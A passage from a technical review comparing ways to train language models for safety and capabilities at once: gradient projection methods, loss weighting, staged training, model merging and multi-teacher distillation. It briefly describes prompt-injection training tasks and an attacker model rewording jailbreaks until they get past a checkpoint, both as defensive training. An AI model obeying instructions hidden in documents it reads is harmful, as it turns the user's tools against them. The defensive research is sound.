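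At 5% harmful data, simple mixing did just as well as SafeGrad, with 3.1% unsafe answers against 3.3%. This fits the measured cosines between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient, which were −0.16 for entirely harmful data, −0.05 for data that was a quarter harmful and +0.02 for entirely benign data. Mathematics prompts in a mixed RL run are benign, so SafeGrad might rarely have anything to remove. The average cosine could still hide local conflicts, but SafeGrad's best results came from tests on data designed to oppose safety.

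### Protecting general ability from safety training

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the other side. Their method, NSPO, runs RL on safety prompts alone and tries to keep it from damaging mathematics, code and general knowledge. Before training, they run 1,000 general prompts through the model and record the inputs to each weight matrix $W$ as the columns of a matrix $K$. They then find the directions that those inputs barely use and project every safety gradient onto them. If $\Delta$ is the resulting change to the weights, $\Delta K\approx0$, and therefore

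$$(W+\Delta)K\approx WK.$$

The matrix gives nearly the same outputs as before on the recorded inputs. Because the outputs are linear in the weights, this holds for large changes as well as small ones, unlike with PCGrad. However, it holds only for inputs like the recorded ones, and an optimizer that rescales each weight separately would break this property.

NSPO also drops the KL penalty. In an ablation, GRPO without the penalty made the model safe but reduced its general ability, while GRPO with a penalty of 0.1 preserved that ability but improved safety much less. NSPO achieved most of the safety gain and kept most of the general ability. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmful answers fell from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench and from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench, while accuracy on competition mathematics went from 74.8% to 75.1%. The largest drop in general ability was about 3 points, in Llama's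 win rate on AlpacaEval. All seven safety benchmarks count harmful answers, so they don't measure whether the model started refusing harmless requests that look alarming. Each training step took 5% to 8% longer than GRPO without a KL penalty, but less time than GRPO with one.

OGPSA, the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, has the same aim but works on gradients, in supervised training and DPO rather than RL. Every few steps it computes a gradient on each of two small reference sets, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along these two gradients. Unlike PCGrad, it removes this part even when it agrees with general ability, so it loses some updates that would have improved both safety and general ability.

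Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 64.3% on following instructions before safety training. After supervised training followed by DPO, it scored 51.9% without OGPSA and 64.0% with it. Safety on StrongREJECT was also slightly higher with OGPSA, at 97.1% compared with 95.5% without it. The paper's headline figure, a rise in average gain from 34.0% to 42.7%, is less informative. It averages relative changes over ten benchmarks, and 7.5 of the 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, a factual test on which accuracy was 0.5% without OGPSA and 3.0% with it.

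Another of its experiments shows that a first-order guarantee quickly stops holding as training changes the model. With DPO, refreshing the reference gradients every five steps kept SimpleQA accuracy at 3.4%, about where it started. Computing them only once, at the start, gave 1.5%, no better than leaving out the projection. Refreshing the gradients adds training time. Supervised training took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 1 hour 49 minutes without it, though mixing in 10,000 general examples took over four hours.

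| Method | Gradient it changes | What it protects | Training tested | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery by module | Every task's | Each task from the others | RL on mathematics, chat and instructions | 0.15% |
| SafeGrad | The customer's task | Safety | Supervised | An extra gradient every step |
| NSPO | Safety | General ability | RL on safety prompts alone | 5–8% per step |
| OGPSA | Safety | General ability | Supervised and DPO | 61% |

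Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation*, estimate that methods like SafeGrad require two to three times as much computation as ordinary training. That estimate may not apply to a mixed RL batch, where the safety gradient comes from rollouts the model has to generate anyway. They instead select training examples whose gradients are nearly perpendicular to those for general ability, using a small model to measure the angles in advance. This looks unpromising for protecting refusal, because *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that low-conflict examples also damaged safety. In RL, a prompt's gradient also changes as the model's responses change, so angles measured in advance may become outdated.

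### When capability prompts do the crowding out

If mathematics is weakening refusal, the published versions of NSPO and OGPSA change the wrong gradient. They trim the safety update and leave the mathematics update unchanged, which in the two-weight example moved safety from −2 to −2.1. SafeGrad's projection goes in the right direction, and PCGrad's partly does. None of the four papers tests its method on an RL batch that mixes mathematics with refusal.

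*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* argues that RL gradients are usually close to perpendicular to each other. If so, even the right projection has little to remove. If the problem is too little safety signal, the remedy is to give safety prompts more weight or use more informative ones.

Reversing NSPO might work better than any of them for a model that already refuses reliably. The trainer would record the model's internal inputs on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look alarming, then keep the mathematics updates out of the directions those inputs use. This would need no reward gradient, so it would still work when every response in a group is safe. But it could also limit mathematics learning considerably, because requests of every kind share most of their language. Niu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when protecting general ability from safety training: a larger set of general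 prompts protected that ability better but left less room for learning safety.

### Would a fixed weight do as well?

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad and several similar methods with simply adding up the losses with equal weights. On three image datasets and a robot benchmark, none of these methods consistently did better than the equally weighted sum.

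The robot result is the most relevant because it involves RL and contradicts an earlier positive result. Yu and colleagues had solved all ten tasks in that benchmark with PCGrad, while an ordinary shared model learned fewer than half. Kurin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two once they normalized rewards within each batch, stored more past experience and penalized large weights. They think the earlier baseline did badly because it lacked reward normalization. PCGrad's apparent benefit may therefore have come partly from compensating for badly scaled rewards, which a developer can fix more directly.

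They also proved that PCGrad amounts to choosing new loss weights at every step. In the two-weight example,

$$(9.3,\,0.9)=1.03\,g_M+4\,g_S,\qquad(9,\,1)=g_M+4\,g_S.$$

Multiplying the safety loss by 4 would have produced exactly the same step as one-sided surgery. That weight also helps when the gradients don't conflict. With a mathematics gradient of (9, 0), it gives a step of (9, 4), so safety improves four times as fast and mathematics loses nothing to first order. But a fixed weight fails when the conflict gets worse. With a mathematics gradient of (9, −6), a weight of 4 still leaves safety falling by 2, while surgery raises the weight to 7. The fixed weight also amplifies the noise in the safety gradient at every step. Surgery by module differs even more from a fixed weight, because each module gets its own weight.

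Kurin and colleagues tested equal weights with good regularization but didn't test tuned weights. In a concurrent review they cite, Xin and colleagues found that well-chosen fixed weights could match the special methods. Neither group worked with large language models, and Kurin and colleagues don't rule out settings where equal weights do worse.

The newer papers mostly leave the objection unanswered. Cai and colleagues tried three mixing ratios, but their comparison with surgery uses only the even mix, without tuned loss weights. They did test normalizing advantages within each task, which alone raised Qwen's average from 40.4 to 41.9, a third of the gain from surgery. In the NSPO ablation, GRPO's KL penalty is only ever zero or 0.1, and no run includes general prompts in the batch. OGPSA's baseline is a single mixture of 10,000 safety and 10,000 general examples, and the paper lists stronger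 baselines with matched computation as future work.

The comparison also favors SafeGrad because it gives safety more weight than simple mixing does. Simple mixing put 100 safety examples among 1,000 others, about 9% of the data, while SafeGrad gave the safety gradient the same weight as the customer's gradient at every step. Some of SafeGrad's advantage could therefore come from a safety weight about ten times as large, and some from the KL loss, rather than from gradient surgery.

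A fair test would train the mixed batch with several safety weights, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and compare the best of these with one-sided surgery over several runs each. Kurin and colleagues argued that the plain sum is easier to tune because each run takes much less time. On 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad took more than a week. But when surgery adds only 163 seconds in 30 hours, tuning the plain sum takes more compute, because a search over four fixed weights takes four full runs and surgery takes one.

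## Is it better to train safety and capabilities separately?

A developer can train safety and capabilities separately and combine the results afterwards, instead of rebalancing a shared batch. Mathematics rewards then can't set the scale for safety advantages, and long solutions can't reduce the weight given to short refusals. But the developer still wants a single model, so both kinds of training eventually have to change the same parameters.

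| Arrangement | What still couples the tasks | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One mixed batch | The weights, and any scaling, clipping or averaging over the batch | Small tasks get too little signal |
| Successive stages | The weights, which each stage takes over from the last | A later stage erases what an earlier one taught |
| Separate models, merged | The weights that several models changed | One model's changes shrink or disappear in the merge |
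| Separate teachers, distilled | The student's weights and batches | The student never tries the behaviour a teacher would reinforce, or copies a teacher's faults |

(Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher.)

### Successive stages

If safety and capabilities are trained in successive stages, nothing corrects the side effects of the last stage. When mathematics comes last, training no longer rewards refusal while the weights change, so the model may forget to refuse. Cai and colleagues saw this kind of forgetting when they trained on mathematics after chat. If safety comes last, the model may lose capabilities instead.

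NVIDIA cites forgetting as one reason to train safety and capabilities together. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it ran RL on 21 environments at once, where an environment is a set of tasks with a way to score the responses. Of the two safety environments, one aimed to reduce over-refusal and the other to improve resistance to jailbreaks. To find hard jailbreaks, NVIDIA had an attacking model repeatedly reword requests and collected the versions that often got past an early supervised checkpoint. Such prompts give RL failures to correct, provided the model still refuses them occasionally.

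NVIDIA found that training on all the environments together gave stable gains, while training on a single one caused "severe regressions" on other benchmarks. It published no figures for this and didn't say whether refusal got worse. The finding is a good argument against training on one task and stopping there, but it doesn't show whether mixing works better than merging or distillation.

NVIDIA didn't mix tasks throughout training either. After the mixed stage, the model went through RL on software engineering alone, because those rollouts are slow and would have delayed the other tasks. NVIDIA found that this stage risked regressions elsewhere. A final stage of preference training followed, with a reward model that could apply written principles on topics such as safety. This may have reversed some of the regressions, but NVIDIA doesn't report refusal rates before and after either stage.

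### Mixing compared with merging

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares mixed and separate training directly, but only for capabilities. All the models started from Qwen3-4B-Base and went through supervised training before GRPO. Five specialist models each trained with GRPO on one domain (mathematics, code, science, instruction following or agent tasks) for 400 steps, and a mixed model trained on all five for 1,000 steps. Every batch had 128 prompts with 16 rollouts each.

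The paper then combined the specialists, either by distillation or by merging their weights. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before RL and $\Delta_k$ for the change that training on domain $k$ made to them, a simple merge is

$$\theta=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_k\Delta_k.$$

Averaging five models sets $\lambda$ to 1/5, so the merged model keeps only a fifth of each specialist's change. TIES, a more elaborate method, discards small changes. Where the remaining changes would move a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only those in the direction with the larger total. If safety training raises a weight by 0.1 and mathematics training lowers it by 0.4, TIES drops the safety change, which is one way a merge could lose refusals.

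| Model | Average score on nine benchmarks | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 48.0 | |
| The specialist for each benchmark's domain | 60.2 | 15,779 |
| Specialists averaged | 53.7 | 15,779 |
| Specialists merged with TIES | 61.0 | 15,779 |
| Specialists distilled into one model | 61.6 | 17,230 |
| Mixed training | 61.2 | 10,051 |

Except for the one made by plain averaging, the combined models scored too close together to rank. Mixed training took 58% of the GPU hours that the specialists and distillation took, largely because it ran for 1,000 steps instead of 2,000. When each specialist was trained for only 200 steps, the mixed model beat the merged one by 4.15 points. That comparison matches the number of steps, but based on the average GPU hours per step, the shorter specialist runs would have needed about a fifth fewer GPU hours than the mixed run.

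There was some interference, but it was small. The code specialist beat the mixed model by about 2 points on both coding benchmarks. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the mixed model scored 73.4% and the mathematics specialist 70.4%. According to the paper's text, mixing helped on 16 of the 30 problems and hurt on 11, but its table shows 12 gains, 9 losses and 9 ties. The mixed model's lead comes from four neighbouring problems, and on the other 26 it was about 2 points worse on average. Each model made 64 attempts per problem, so many of the differences could be chance. About seven look real, four of them gains and three losses. An average refusal rate could also hide worse resistance to one type of jailbreak if resistance to another type improved.

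Merging also caused interference. Merging the code specialist with the instruction-following specialist lowered its score on one coding benchmark from 65.0 to 59.3, while merging it with the agent specialist raised the score to 66.5. The specialists had largely changed the same weights. In the layer the paper examined, each run changed roughly 30% of the weights, and the published overlap implies that nearly two-thirds of the weights changed in one run also changed in another, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

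The best argument for separate training in *To Mix or To Merge* comes from a test of an ability that no reward covered. Each model saw its own reasoning on a problem, without the final answer, and had to judge whether the reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The model before RL scored 83.3, the merged model 82.3, the distilled model 81.0, and the mixed model only 58.1. In a mixed run without safety prompts, no reward would cover refusal either, so it could decline in a similar way.

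Some of that drop may come from formatting, because the paper counted any response without a readable verdict as a rejection. On instruction following, the mixed model scored 27.5, although about 94% of its responses were correct. It must therefore have rejected correct work, or given no readable verdict on it, in about two-thirds of all cases. The paper tested only one wording, so its results can't separate poor judgment from a failure to state the verdict.

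### Distilling several teachers into one model

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi, the model's developer, designed this method to avoid a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes another worse. After general supervised training, Xiaomi trained separate teachers for areas including search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety alignment. For safety, a judge model scored responses against detailed criteria.

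The student then answers prompts from all the domains. The teacher for each domain reads the student's response and computes how likely it would have been to choose each token. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $y_{<t}$ the response so far. The update makes a token more likely if the teacher rates it higher than the student does, and less likely if the teacher rates it lower.

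As a rough example, we can treat refusing a harmful request as a single choice. If the student refuses 60% of the time and the teacher 95%, a refusal gets an advantage of $\log(0.95/0.6)=+0.46$, and a compliant answer gets $\log(0.05/0.4)=-2.08$.

This avoids some of the problems of a mixed GRPO batch. The advantage doesn't depend on other responses to the same prompt, so there are no zero-variance groups, and one rollout per prompt is enough. Every teacher's signal is also a difference of log-probabilities, so a domain can't dominate merely because its reward has a larger scale. (Xiaomi by default adds a multiple of an ordinary reward-based advantage, which brings both problems back for that part of the signal.)

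Response length can still create an imbalance. Xiaomi's formula averages over the tokens of each response, but the formula in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* sums over them, so a long solution can count for much more than a short refusal. NVIDIA had already run into a similar problem in the supervised training of *Nemotron 3 Super*, where averaging the loss over all tokens made the model markedly worse at tasks with long inputs and short outputs. A second stage that weighted every conversation equally restored its performance on those tasks.

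Distillation also can't easily restore a behaviour that the student has stopped producing, because its pull, like that of GRPO's KL penalty, fades as the behaviour becomes rare. In the same simplified setting, if the student refuses 1% of the time and the teacher 99%, the average pull on the log-odds of refusing is 0.09, which is still more than three times the 0.026 from GRPO with eight rollouts.

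In Xiaomi's results, the student matched or beat the best teacher on 8 of 12 benchmarks. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 89.3 to 94.1, just above the teacher's 93.9. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, its score rose from 67.8 to 73.4, just below the teacher's 74.2. On BrowseComp, a web-search test, the student scored only 45.4, compared with the teacher's 51.7.

The creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, even though the best available teacher for it was an earlier version of the student. Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in every domain is therefore too strong. None of the 12 benchmarks measures safety, so the results don't show how much the student learned from the safety teacher.

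### NVIDIA's move from one mixture to many teachers

NVIDIA kept its mixed RL stage in later models but began to add teachers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models. Only the larger one, Super, learned from several specialized teachers after RL.

| Model | Mixed RL stage | Rollouts per batch | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 21 environments, two for safety | 4,096 | None |
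| Nemotron 3 Ultra | All available environments, including safety | 8,192 | More than ten, including one for agent safety |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Checkable tasks and preference rewards, with safety not mentioned | 8,192 | Agents, reasoning, alignment and vision |

NVIDIA gradually changed how it used preference rewards. It trained Nemotron 3 Nano with a preference model in a separate stage. For Nemotron 3 Super, it used one throughout the mixed stage and again in a separate stage. For Nemotron 3.5, it combined RLVR and preference training in a single stage, scoring each response with whichever scorer suited its environment, and then trained an alignment teacher mainly on preferences.

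NVIDIA added the teachers for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* because the growing mixture diluted each domain's signal and became harder to balance. The agent safety teacher learned to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. In each training task, a user made a harmless request, and the document needed to fulfil it contained an instruction to misuse another tool. A program counted the attack as resisted if the agent didn't make the tool call the attacker wanted.

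NVIDIA trained another teacher on instruction following and honesty, and adjusted the reward for abstaining as training went on. It included preference training in this teacher's RL to keep the teacher's behaviour from collapsing, so the teacher itself learned from a mixture.

This teacher provides the clearest evidence that distillation can pass on honesty alongside capabilities. Ultra was tested on factual questions, with a non-hallucination score that rises when a model abstains instead of answering wrongly. It scored 4.8 after supervised training and 46.3 after mixed RL. Distillation raised this to 78.7, compared with 87.0 for the teacher. The later Nemotron 3.5 report gives the distilled model an accuracy of 25.3% on the test, so it was still answering some questions. But NVIDIA didn't try adding the same abstention training to the mixed run, so the gain may come more from the extra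 training than from the separate teacher.

Distillation worked poorly when the student and teacher had been trained on different supervised data. On GDPval, a test of office work, Ultra's score rose only from 28.9 to 35.3. It reached 46.7, close to the teacher's 49.5, when distillation followed brief supervised training on data like the teacher's. NVIDIA suggests that the student's responses were too unfamiliar for the teacher to score reliably. A safety teacher that reasons about harmful requests very differently from the student could have the same problem.

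Interference returned during distillation in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. Scores on some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined, so NVIDIA split distillation into two stages, starting with the domains that improved quickly and tended to regress later.

It also used a "self-anchor", a frozen copy of the student's starting checkpoint, as the teacher for environments that no specialist covered. The anchor gives no signal until the student drifts from it. With safety prompts, it would work like a KL penalty measured on refusals rather than on mathematics rollouts, which is useful if the starting model already refuses well. But in the first stage, all the uncovered environments together received only 5% of the prompts, or about 26 of the 512 in a batch.

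The second stage doubled the anchor's share but weakened each correction, because NVIDIA replaced every teacher with a blend of 20% teacher and 80% current student to keep training stable. In the refusal example, the blend changes the advantage of a compliant answer from −2.08 to −0.19.

### A student can inherit a teacher's loss of refusal

Routing prompts to teachers by subject creates another risk. If RL on code has made a coding teacher less likely to refuse, and a harmful programming request goes to that teacher, the student learns to comply. The safety teacher can't prevent this directly, because it scores only its own prompts. Similarly, a mathematics teacher that never outputs "I don't know" will discourage that answer on mathematics problems, even if an honesty teacher rewards it on factual questions. A developer should therefore test every teacher for refusal and honesty before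 distillation, and send harmful requests to the safety teacher regardless of subject. Xiaomi and NVIDIA don't report refusal rates for their capability teachers.

Distillation can also just move the mixing to an earlier step. Beam's teacher learned its safety behaviour in a mixed RL run, so any interference in that run would have reached Beam too.

NVIDIA's published results don't show which arrangement protects safety best. The main benchmark tables for Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron 3.5 Super include no tests of refusal, jailbreaks or over-refusal, nor does the table of Ultra's distillation results. NVIDIA also doesn't mention a run without the safety environments in its accounts of its RL stages. Measuring refusal and over-refusal before and after such a run would show whether two safety environments out of 21 were enough to make a difference.
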